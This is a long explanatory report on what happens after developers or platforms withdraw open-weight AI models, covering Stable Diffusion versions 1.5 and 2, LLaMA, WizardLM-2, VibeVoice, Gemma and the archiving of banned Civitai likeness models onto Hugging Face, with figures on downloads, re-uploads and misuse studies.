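Several people in the thread believed that Stability AI had been holding back version 1.5 until it could make sexual images and fake pornography of celebrities harder to produce. One of them thought it was too late, because users had quickly learned to switch off the filter on version 1.4, and predicted that restricting later versions would "only result in fewer people deciding to upgrade". About five weeks later, Stability AI released a more restricted version.

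### What version 2 left out

Stable Diffusion has three main parts. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers. A denoising network starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those numbers, and a decoder turns the result into a full-size picture. Version 1.5 also comes with a safety checker, which only checks finished images, comparing each with a list of unwanted concepts. In the model card, which survives in copies such as Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the developers wrote that the training data contained adult material and that they intended people to use the checker. But people who run the model on their own computers can leave the checker out.

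For version 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said this was to protect children. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote on the chat service Discord, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, or "not safe for work", means sexual or otherwise explicit.) A model that has learned to draw both children and sexual content may be able to combine them. Filtering the data is harder to undo than adding a checker because users cannot switch on something the model never learned, although they can still try to teach it through fine-tuning.

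Stability AI filtered the data with a classifier that estimated how likely each image was to be explicit. It set the limit at 0.1, so the filter removed images with even a modest chance of being explicit, presumably including many harmless ones.

Stable Diffusion 2 produced larger and noticeably better images, as Meyer (2022) wrote in Fortune, but many users were unhappy. The Algorithmic Bridge published a commentary titled *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*. Some users objected to the filtering itself, while others found that their old prompts no longer worked the same way. Version 2 had a different text encoder, which converted the same words into different numbers for the denoising network. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, one user noticed that prompting was "very different from before". Another had just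 spent about five hours fine-tuning version 1.5.

Stability AI released version 2.1 about two weeks later. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company announced that it had filtered the data less strictly and that many old prompts worked again. According to the model card in Microsoft's catalogue, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, Stability AI trained version 2 for another 55,000 steps with the limit at 0.1, and then 155,000 steps with the limit at 0.98, which excludes only images that the classifier is almost certain about.

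This is a problem for the self-correction argument, which relies on commercial pressure to make developers fix their products. Here the pressure seems to have come from users who disliked the fix, and Stability AI loosened the filter within two weeks. Version 2.1 was still more filtered than 1.5, whose developers had selected images for their size, looks and lack of watermarks. But users could avoid even the milder filter by staying with 1.5. Those who most wanted the missing images had the best reason to do so, and they were also the people the filter was meant to hinder.

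### Add-ons that fit only the old weights

People who want Stable Diffusion to draw a particular character or imitate a particular style usually make or download a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file that modifies the model's behaviour, rather than retrain the whole model.

A layer in the network contains a grid of weights, W. The maker of a LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two much thinner grids, A and B. When the model runs, the software adds the product of B and A to W, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million weights. At a rank of 16, a standard setting used in *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026), A and B together contain only 32,000.

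Storing only A and B makes LoRAs easy to create and share, but it also ties them to one base model. A and B are corrections to a particular W and make little sense when added to a different one. Some cannot be added at all, because the grids that connect text to image have different shapes. Version 1.5 represents each piece of a prompt as 768 numbers, while version 2 uses 1,024. Someone with fifty favourite LoRAs for 1.5 would have to replace or retrain them all to move to version 2.

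There are many of these add-ons. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, more than two years after version 2 came out. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open-weight family from Black Forest Labs. Excluding variants with very few downloads, it found 10,991 for Stable Diffusion and 4,358 for Flux. The first figure covers every version of Stable Diffusion, and Flux had only been out since August 2024, so the counts are better evidence of the size of the older collection than of what people now prefer.

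Researchers also still use the old weights. *Provenance Signatures*, from October 2026, uses version 1.5 as the base model in most of its experiments and includes version 2.1 among its comparison models. A familiar base makes it easier to compare new results with earlier ones.

### A model small enough for an ordinary computer

Version 1.5 also needs little hardware. Its denoising network works on a compressed image one-eighth as wide and one-eighth as high as the final picture. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 numbers to describe, and its compressed form takes 16,384, or 48 times fewer. The network processes the whole compressed image at every denoising step, so the smaller size saves a lot of computation.

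Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoising network has about 0.9 billion parameters, according to ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-unet*, a converted copy. A compact version of the whole model fits in a 2.13-gigabyte file. Stability AI's later Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has 8 billion parameters and needs roughly 10 to 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to KDnuggets, a data-science site.

A University of Virginia image-generation guide for spring 2026 recommends 3.5 for new projects that need readable text in the picture. It still describes 1.5 as practical for people with existing workflows, and notes that small models suit limited hardware.

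Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these causes contributes. Dislike of filtering cannot be the whole explanation, because version 2.1 later gained loyal users. When the official demo of 2.1 stopped working, the user Adeyboy started a thread titled *I had a reply from HF re 2.1*, in which one person complained that later versions were worse, more restricted and heavier on resources. Many users have nevertheless switched to newer models. The Virginia guide treats SDXL, a larger model that Stability AI released in 2023, as the practical standard for many kinds of work.

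### Abuse images in the training data

In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University found that LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web, included links to hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had trained it on parts of this collection. The discovery gave people a reason to want the model withdrawn, regardless of what they thought of its successors.

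IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 "particularly implicated" in the production of abuse imagery. It also argues that any use of the model, however innocent, revictimises the children whose pictures were in its training data. Its writers, who describe themselves as AI safety experts, had been asking companies why they still offered the model.

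The evidence that offenders were using open-weight image models was already strong. In June 2023, Stanford researchers and the child-safety organisation Thorn reported that people were making abuse imagery with such models, and that some had fine-tuned them on images of real victims. That October, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that collects reports of this material, published a study of one dark-web forum. It examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images from a single month and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal.

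The evidence about version 1.5 in particular is less direct. IEEE Spectrum did not break down the images by model, and it is often hard to tell from a picture which model made it. It is also unclear how much the abuse images in LAION-5B added to what 1.5 could do. They were a tiny part of the collection, and Mostaque's worry about version 2 would apply to any model trained on both pictures of children and adult pornography, even if every picture was legal. The argument about the victims does not depend on either uncertainty.

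Each company involved had a reason for not acting. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it had neither released nor maintained Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that it had used filtered data and other safeguards for later models. Hugging Face did not directly say why it hosted the model, but recommended a safer variant. A Civitai spokesperson said the company did not know what data had gone into 1.5 and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Civitai's claim that it did not know the data is hard to accept, since the model card names the LAION datasets.

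### Runway deletes the page and others restore it

The IEEE Spectrum article reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was gone from Hugging Face when its writers checked again in late August 2024. Hugging Face told them that it had not removed the model and suggested they ask Runway, which did not reply. The writers thought their questions had prompted the deletion. The timing fits, but Runway gave them no explanation.

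The article called the removal a major triumph, but acknowledged that 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives were still on Civitai. The model may already have been back on Hugging Face when the article appeared. According to a dataset of Hugging Face model pages, Comfy Org, the organisation behind a popular program for running image models, opened an archive of 1.5 on 29 August. The archive, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, contains a 4.27-gigabyte file and the compact version.

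Another uploader, ZXC172, later posted an archive page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, which describes Comfy Org's larger file as the "exact original hash-identical model as uploaded by RunwayML". A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight would almost certainly change the code, so two files with the same hash can be treated as identical. If the description is right, people who use Comfy Org's copy are using the same model that Runway deleted.

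The deletion did break some software. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image models, can load a model from a single file of weights, but it also needs a description of how the layers fit together. For models based on 1.5, it fetched that description from Runway's page. Dhruv Nair, who was working on a repair, said the library would still work for anyone who had the page's files saved on their computer. Everyone else could have it use the description from DreamShaper, a derivative of 1.5.

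Some users did not realise that the model had been deleted. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 thought the page was missing because of a problem with their licence agreement and asked Hugging Face to reset the agreement. Another user directed them to a re-upload with the same content.

That re-upload belongs to a community group that has one listed member and describes its interest as "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". In November 2025, the group's Hugging Face page, *SD v1.5*, showed 2.36 million downloads of 1.5 and another 476,000 of a companion model that fills in missing parts of a picture. These counts normally cover the past month. People now build on the re-upload as they once built on Runway's page. For example, one converted version on Hugging Face lists the re-upload as the source of its weights.

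Downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 seem to have fallen since the deletion. Runway's page had over 6 million in the month before it, according to a count quoted by IEEE Spectrum. In 2025, Hawkins and colleagues reported over 3 million a month on Hugging Face, still well ahead of the main Flux model's 1.1 million. The deletion may have caused part of the decline by breaking old links or scattering users among several copies, but better models were also coming out.

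These download figures do not measure how many people use the model. Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page had collected 10,800 likes, whereas the community page had 886 in November 2025 despite its millions of downloads. One likely explanation is that much of the traffic comes from programs that fetch the model automatically, and that their owners only had to change the address. Even so, version 1.5 is downloaded far more than some of its successors. In July 2026, a Hugging Face collection by the user xychen0335 showed 43,100 downloads for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

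### What people still make with these models

Recent studies of misuse mostly count models, because researchers can find those in public but can't see the pictures people make at home. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models whose uploaders advertised them for purposes that the major sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting separate versions and copies on different sites. About three-quarters were for sexual content, much of it legal in many countries, but 1,105 fell into a category for sexual content involving minors.

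Stable Diffusion versions 1 and 2 were the second most common family of base models, with 4,812 of the total, or about a fifth. The old weights were therefore still a common starting point for harmful models in May 2026, when the data end, though the family's share of the category on minors may be different. Wang and colleagues also found that about 12% of the models were still available through an archive site after the original platforms had banned them.

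The problem has continued with newer models. Hawkins and colleagues identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants for making images of identifiable people, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Of 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and many uploaders indicated that they meant the models for sexual images. People made variants from both Stable Diffusion and Flux, and did so at a faster rate after Flux was released. Even if every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared, many of the people who abuse it could switch to another model.

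A successor can still be safer than the model it replaces. Stability AI states in its annual integrity report that, during the reporting period, it tested all its generative models for the ability to produce child abuse imagery and found no problems. Such tests are a good reason to prefer a new model for a new product, but they have no effect on people who keep using Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they describe a model only as it was before users fine-tuned it.

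### Version 2 disappears as well

Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* page was still online in September 2025. On 14 November, users reported that the official pages for versions 2 and 2.1 had stopped loading, according to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem*. Stability AI had either deleted the pages or made them private, but users can't easily tell which.

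The same kind of software failed again when the person who started the thread tried to convert an add-on for version 2. The add-on's weights were on their own computer, but Diffusers was looking for a description on the missing 2.1 page. In *Repository Not Found for url*, xzhang14 reported that an optional image-generation exercise in a course from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI also failed because the program could no longer find version 2. A member of the course staff fixed the exercise by adding a local copy of the model.

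Others had copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 too. The user rigvedrs (2025) uploaded one on 27 November, in a change labelled *Upload Stable Diffusion 2.1 model*. Microsoft's catalogue still listed the model in March 2026. A version for Apple computers remained on Hugging Face under Apple's account, with its own *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*.

In the forum thread *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a user who missed the model's colours and less polished look asked whether anyone could bring it back. A second user offered to pay for hosting, and a third set up a working demo from a copy. Some users now wanted to keep version 2, although people had complained three years earlier that it was a poor replacement for 1.5.

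Stability AI does not appear to have publicly explained the removal. lzwjava's *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository* attributes the removal to the company retiring old models and preparing for the European Union's AI Act. This is plausible, but the page is labelled as AI-generated and does not quote the company.

Whatever the reason, the removal had an odd result for safety. Stability AI had made version 2 partly to fix problems with models like 1.5, and it could take down its own pages for version 2 but not other people's copies of 1.5. Later that November, someone looking on Hugging Face for a small, early Stable Diffusion model would have found a well-known page for the less filtered version and only scattered copies of the more filtered one.

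## How do copies survive deletion, and has deletion ever worked?

Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been downloaded millions of times when its official page disappeared, so, unsurprisingly, somebody uploaded it again. A less popular model might not return, because that depends mostly on how many people still have the files and are willing to upload them.

### Where a model's files are after a week

People often keep a copy of a model without meaning to. Much of the software for running models downloads the weights the first time a user asks for them and saves them in a cache, a folder it reads from on later runs. The setup commands in alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, a Hugging Face page for a Microsoft language model, use a folder called .cache/huggingface. Deleting the model's page does not delete the files saved in that folder.

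Companies make copies too. To sell access to a new model, a cloud company has to put the weights on its own servers, and it has a commercial reason to do so quickly. OctoAI, one such company, had just launched WizardLM-2 in April 2024 when Microsoft withdrew the model.

Hobbyists soon make smaller versions through quantization, which rounds each weight to fit in fewer bits. For example, MaziyarPanahi's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* offers versions of the same Microsoft model at 2 to 8 bits per weight. Others fine-tune the model and publish the result. A fully fine-tuned model contains its own complete set of weights, so it keeps working if the original disappears.

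This copying has become a large part of how open-weight models reach their users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* analyses Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and describes a growing set of people and groups who compress, adapt or repackage other developers' models. One of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models posted in the final year. The second most downloaded model posted that year appears to be the community re-upload of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

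Some copies are on peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent, which splits a file into pieces. People send each other the pieces they have while they download the rest. A company can ask a website to remove the link that starts the download, but there is no central server from which it could delete the file. The download works as long as the people online have every piece between them, so it stops working if they all lose interest and disconnect.

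Most copying can happen soon after a model's release. According to Hugging Face (2026), interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. A developer who takes a month to discover a fault may therefore be too late to prevent most of it.

### How a hash proves that a copy is exact

Someone who downloads a re-upload from a stranger can check whether it is the original model by comparing its hash with the original's, as with the archived copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. There are about 10^77 possible codes, so the chance that two different files match by accident is negligible.

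To check that a copy matches the deleted original, a user needs a record of the original file's hash, ideally from before the deletion. Hugging Face shows the SHA-256 hash of large files, so a saved version of the model's page can provide one. The user then calculates the new copy's hash, and if the two match, every weight is the same.

If an uploader supplies both the file and its hash, a match shows that the download arrived undamaged, but not that it came from the original developer. A mismatch doesn't prove that the file contains a different model, because converting a model to another format or rounding its weights changes the hash completely, even though the model may behave almost exactly as before. Hashes can therefore confirm that a copy is exact, but they are a poor way to find every copy of a model.

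### How likely is a re-upload?

A short calculation shows why the number of holders matters so much. Suppose that N people have a copy and that each of them independently re-uploads it with probability p. The chance that a particular person does not re-upload it is 1 − p, and the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one re-upload appears is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each person who holds a copy of a withdrawn model has an independent 0.5% chance of re-uploading it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 5% with 10 holders, 39% with 100 and more than 99% with 1,000. GPT-4chan had over a thousand downloads before Hugging Face blocked it, so on these assumptions someone was almost certain to re-upload it.

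Nobody has measured p, and 0.5% is only an illustration. N is also uncertain, because download counts are a poor guide to how many people still have the files.

The formula also assumes that the holders decide independently, which they don't. Sometimes this makes no difference. For example, many people will not upload a model once somebody else has, but by then a re-upload already exists.

The chance of a re-upload can change much more when something influences all the holders at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a deletion makes the news. If it does, each holder has a 5% chance of re-uploading the model, and if it doesn't, nobody does. Each holder's overall chance is still 0.5%, but with 1,000 holders the chance of any re-upload is about 10%, compared with over 99% if they decided independently. A legal threat that frightened every holder could also greatly reduce the chance. Publicity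 raises it, and a controversial deletion usually gets some.

### Four withdrawals by large companies

#### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta began offering approved researchers LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, in four sizes. A week later, a link posted on 4chan led to a BitTorrent download of the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through various torrents. The change history in baffo32's *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf* shows that a copy of the smallest version was on Hugging Face by 5 March.

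On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl, on the grounds that it was hosting the model or helping people to download it. Other users had made their own copies of the repository, and GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The takedown could not remove the copies of the model that people were sharing by torrent.

In a June letter to Meta, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked what else the company had done to limit the damage. They wrote that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors" (Senator Hawley's office, 2023).

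In February 2025, nearly two years after the leak, huggyllama's copy, *llama-7b*, had 193,615 downloads in a month, and people had published 590 add-ons for it. The page asks people to use the files only if they have Meta's approval and have lost their own copy or had trouble converting it. Most of the people downloading it probably don't meet those conditions.

#### WizardLM-2

Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 within hours of its release on 15 April 2024 because the Microsoft researchers who released it had skipped a safety check. The next day, in a post that Android Authority reproduced, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or offensive text. Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before release, according to an employee's account in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model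 Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

This is close to what the self-correction argument predicts. The company found a mistake in its own process and acted the same day, before anyone had shown that the model was harmful. But several people had already downloaded the model and soon uploaded it again, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

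OctoAI kept its copy running and had another company, Vijil, test it for toxicity. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33, against 89.46 for the model Microsoft had built it from, where a higher score means less toxic output. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good result. The overall scores are also a little odd, because another model in the comparison has a lower total than its score in any single category. Still, the test gives no sign that WizardLM-2 was unusually toxic, so the episode is better evidence of how fast a model spreads than of the danger of this one.

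Microsoft had announced three sizes of WizardLM-2. The user alpindale re-uploaded the largest and links to a re-upload of the smallest, but not to one of the middle size. The team seems never to have posted the middle model's weights. If so, Microsoft could still withhold only that size. In July 2026, alpindale's copy of the largest had 9,808 downloads in a month.

#### VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that can produce a conversation of up to 90 minutes between four speakers. On 5 September, Microsoft announced that people had used the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). It did not describe the misuse in that notice, but the obvious danger is that people will use such a model to impersonate others.

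In an early version of the notice, Microsoft said it had disabled the repository until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". It could not have met that condition while other people had the files. In the later version, Microsoft instead says it has removed the speech-generation code.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. In *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of the model's documentation, Microsoft marks the larger version's weights as disabled and gives "widespread misuse" as the reason for removing the installation instructions, but the document still links to the smaller version's weights.

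Other people kept the larger model and the missing code. *vibevoice-models*, a collection of copies on Hugging Face, traces its larger model to an upload on 4 September, the day before Microsoft's notice. Some developers date the removal to the 4th, so the uploader may have been reacting to it. Later, Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf* converted the larger model to work with Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library, which made the model easier to use in at least one respect than it had been before Microsoft withdrew it.

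The *vibevoice-models* page also describes a spoken disclaimer, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests as safeguards built into the weights. The log cannot be built in, because a file of weights cannot send a record to Microsoft. The disclaimer and watermark could survive in a copy, but a user can remove them if the surrounding code adds them.

#### Gemma

Google's Gemma is a family of open-weight language models. In autumn 2025, people could also try it in AI Studio, Google's website for developers to experiment with its models. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her and made up links to news articles about them. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes a 1 November post in which Google wrote that it had seen non-developers asking Gemma factual questions, a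 use it had never intended. WTMA reported that Google therefore removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available to developers through its API.

Senator Marsha Blackburn was not satisfied. In a letter of 21 November, published in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she wrote that the model "has not been contained" and pointed out that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google could not do this to the copies of Gemma that developers already had, though it could shut down Gemini, its hosted model, which she said did not invent allegations when asked the same question.

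Blackburn wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though this is probably the number of downloads, not people. By April 2026 the figure was over 400 million, with more than 100,000 variants, according to The Next Web (2026). By then Google was offering a newer version, *Gemma 4*, in AI Studio as well as for download.

| Case | Why the company acted | Time available beforehand | What it removed | What remained or came back |
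|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Somebody leaked weights meant for approved researchers | One week to researchers, then 17 days in public before the GitHub notice | 403 GitHub repositories in one notice | Torrents, copies on Hugging Face and hundreds of add-ons |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | The team had skipped toxicity testing | A few hours | The model's pages on GitHub and Hugging Face | Re-uploads of two sizes, compressed versions and hosted services |
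| VibeVoice, 2025 | People had misused it | About 10 days | The speech-generation code and the larger model's weights | Copies of both. The smaller model's weights stayed up |
| Gemma, 2025 | It made false allegations and the public was using a developers' tool | Weights already public | Access through AI Studio | The weights and the API, which Google left in place |

Like Meta when it closed the Galactica demo, Google did not try to withdraw the weights. The other three cases are better tests of deletion, and deletion failed in all three. WizardLM-2 is the most striking because Microsoft could hardly have acted much faster.

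### Deletions that nobody noticed

These cases are well known partly because the deletion failed. An unknown programmer deleting a model that nobody misses attracts less attention than Microsoft deleting one that everyone can still download, so a list of famous withdrawals will make deletion look less effective than it is.

Deletion has worked most clearly for hosted models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) checked fifteen models it had used through online services. Ten were no longer available by 17 August 2026, about ten weeks after the last measurements, so nobody could repeat the study as it was first designed. The same paper mentions other researchers who could not resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew its text-davinci-003 model.

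*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 repositories of language models and found that 95, or 0.2%, had become inaccessible by the end of the study, though some owners may only have renamed their pages. The study did not look for copies elsewhere, so it does not show how often deletion works. Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of deleted models and searched for copies of each one.

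Many of them would probably be gone. Hugging Face reports that about half of the models on its platform have fewer than 200 downloads in total. The roughly one million such models that *Economies of Open Intelligence* excluded from its analysis had only 2.4% of all downloads. If a model has 200 downloads and most of them came from automated programs, perhaps ten people have a copy. On the earlier assumptions, that gives a 5% chance of a re-upload. The real chance may be lower, since people have less reason to re-upload a model that few wanted.

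This is some comfort, but developers and platforms seldom need to withdraw a model that almost nobody has. The exception would be a small, specialised model made for a harmful purpose and reported soon after it appeared. Even then, a search that found no public copies could not rule out a copy on somebody's hard drive.

### Datasets that researchers kept using

The evidence is better for datasets, the collections of examples that developers use to train models. Like models, datasets are files that people download and copy. Researchers usually name the datasets they use in their papers, so others can count uses after a withdrawal.

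Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied two datasets whose creators withdrew them in April 2019 after criticism over privacy. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of face photographs, and DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus. The team sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives and checked which ones had used the data. In the sampled papers from 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, counting derivatives. Scaled up to all the citing papers from that year, that would be about 270 and 365 uses. The true numbers may be higher, because the team did not know of every derivative.

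The MS-Celeb-1M dataset survived deletion in much the same way as the AI models. People could still download the original from a torrent site and the Internet Archive, and there were five datasets derived from it and 20 GitHub repositories of models trained on it.

Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC dataset anywhere, so it is one of the few documented cases in which deletion may have removed a popular file from public view. But two derived datasets containing its images were still available, and researchers mostly used those. DukeMTMC had more recorded uses in 2020 than MS-Celeb-1M, even though its original was harder to find.

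The creators did not make it clear that people should stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised, but not through the dataset's official channels. When Microsoft deleted its dataset, it also removed the official copy of the licence, which prohibited redistributing the data. An explicit request not to use the datasets might have worked better, at least with researchers who care about their reputations and whose papers have to pass peer review.

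*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on GitHub using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. Use may have declined as the field moved on to other data. But the study searched Google for the dataset's name and the word "GitHub", which could easily miss some projects. It also describes the withdrawn datasets as no longer publicly available, whereas Peng and colleagues had found two places that still offered MS-Celeb-1M. The fall from 21 to four is therefore weak evidence that the withdrawal worked.

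### Who can run a surviving copy?

A copy can survive without anyone using it. One re-upload of the smallest LLaMA, *LLama 7B Hugging Face model*, had three downloads in a month, while huggyllama's copy of the same model had nearly 200,000. But a high download count doesn't always mean that many people use a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of OPT-125M, an old Meta model that a popular program downloads automatically whenever its developers test their code.

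Memory is a more serious obstacle to running a large model than finding the files. A computer normally has to hold all the weights in memory at once, which takes roughly the number of weights times the size of each. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Quantizing them to 4 bits cuts the total to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
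|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, smallest | 6.7 billion | 13 GB | 3.4 GB |
| LLaMA, largest | 65 billion | 130 GB | 33 GB |
| WizardLM-2, largest | 141 billion | 282 GB | 71 GB |
| Llama 3.1, largest | 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB |

These figures are minimums. The compressed files in mlx-community's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit* total about 80 gigabytes, partly because the rounding method stores some extra numbers, and running the model also takes memory for the text it is processing. WizardLM-2 uses only part of its network for each word, which reduces calculation, but the computer still has to keep the rest ready.

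A good laptop can run the smallest LLaMA at 4 bits, but almost nobody has a home computer that can run the largest Llama 3.1, even compressed. When LLaMA leaked, EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, said that most people did not own the hardware to run its largest version "at all, let alone efficiently", according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

That limit soon began to weaken. *Runaway LLaMA* describes one user who ran the largest version on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with at most 80 gigabytes of memory. The user had presumably compressed the weights, which would not have fitted at 16 bits. Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes.

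People without such hardware can pay somebody else to run the model. In October 2026, two and a half years after Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page still listed the largest version at $0.62 per million tokens. But these customers depend on the company hosting the model, which can switch it off.

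## How far can hosting platforms limit access to a model?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, the hosting platform often has more influence over them than the developer does, because most new users still need somewhere to download them. Platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai cannot delete copies from people's computers, but they can make a model harder to find, download or use, which stops only some people.

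### Five measures and the people they stop

| Measure | What the platform does | Who it stops | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling a repository | Blocks downloads of the files, sometimes leaving the page up | People who know of no other copy, and programs that fetch the files automatically | Anyone who kept the files or can find a re-upload |
| Gated access | Makes people accept terms, share contact details or wait for approval | People who want to stay anonymous, and applicants the uploader turns down | Anyone willing to lie on a form or get the files from an approved user |
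| Hiding from search | Keeps the page but leaves it out of search results | People who are only browsing | Anyone with a link |
| Switching off hosted use | Closes the web app that runs the model | People without the hardware or skill to run it themselves | Anyone who can run the downloaded weights |
| Banning an account | Stops a user from publishing under that name | Uploaders who have built up a following | Uploaders who open a new account, and people who only download |

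Hugging Face has given itself broad powers to use these measures. It can remove or disable content and suspend accounts, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. It can also "unrank" content, which makes it harder to find, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content*. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to the policy text ConductAtlas quotes.

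Hugging Face reserves the right to act against new kinds of risk that its rules do not yet list. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* found no similar clause among the 325 platforms it compared. A gap in the rules is therefore unlikely to be the reason a harmful model stays on Hugging Face.

How far a platform can limit access depends largely on what people report. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, where other users can see the complaint and the company's answer. A public report is less suitable for a woman who has found a model for making fake nude pictures of her, since it would point other people to the model. The company also accepts reports by email.

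Hugging Face decides difficult cases one at a time. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes weighing the tensions in each context and discussing them with staff and users. This is reasonable for an unusual model like GPT-4chan, but much harder when thousands of models are uploaded at once.

### Civitai's ban and the move to Hugging Face

Payment processors pressured Civitai because they did not want to be associated with the nonconsensual pornography that people were making with models from the site. In May 2025, Civitai announced a ban on models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that it then deleted at least 50,000 of these models.

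404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users had started organising an archive on Discord earlier that month, when the site first indicated that its rules would change. Civitai then gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models. This was fair to the uploaders, but it also let the archivists see which models to save and gave them time to save them. They shared a program for moving models to Hugging Face in batches, and by July more than 5,000 of the banned models were on that site.

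The archivists gave many of the copies meaningless names such as "Test model" and ran a separate website where people could look up a deleted model and find its new location. The uploaders had in effect hidden the models from Hugging Face's search themselves. People who knew about the website could still find them easily, but Hugging Face's staff and the women depicted would have had more trouble.

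If the two counts are comparable, about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. The share that survived somewhere is probably higher, because the archivists were still adding models and may have used other sites too. Use of the deleted models may also have fallen by less than nine-tenths, because archivists have good reason to save the most popular models first.

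A few Hugging Face users seem to have posted much of the transferred material, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in Transformer, a news site about AI. A handful of organised people can therefore bring back models that hardly any ordinary user would have re-uploaded.

Hugging Face might have been able to detect many of the copies automatically. Wagner and Cetinic had a spreadsheet of the deleted models with the SHA-256 hash of each file, and 404 Media used their data to find the re-uploads. A platform with such a list could check the hash of every new file against it. This would have missed altered files but made a simple batch transfer harder.

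### What Hugging Face did about the copies

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week after the article appeared, the models were still up, and Transformer found others that were plainly for making sexual images of celebrities. One was for making sexual images of an actress, and she looked like a teenager in them.

Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links to models. By 24 July 2025, the company had removed some of them but left others, and had not banned the most active uploaders. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said that the team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of. She did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company was looking for such models itself.

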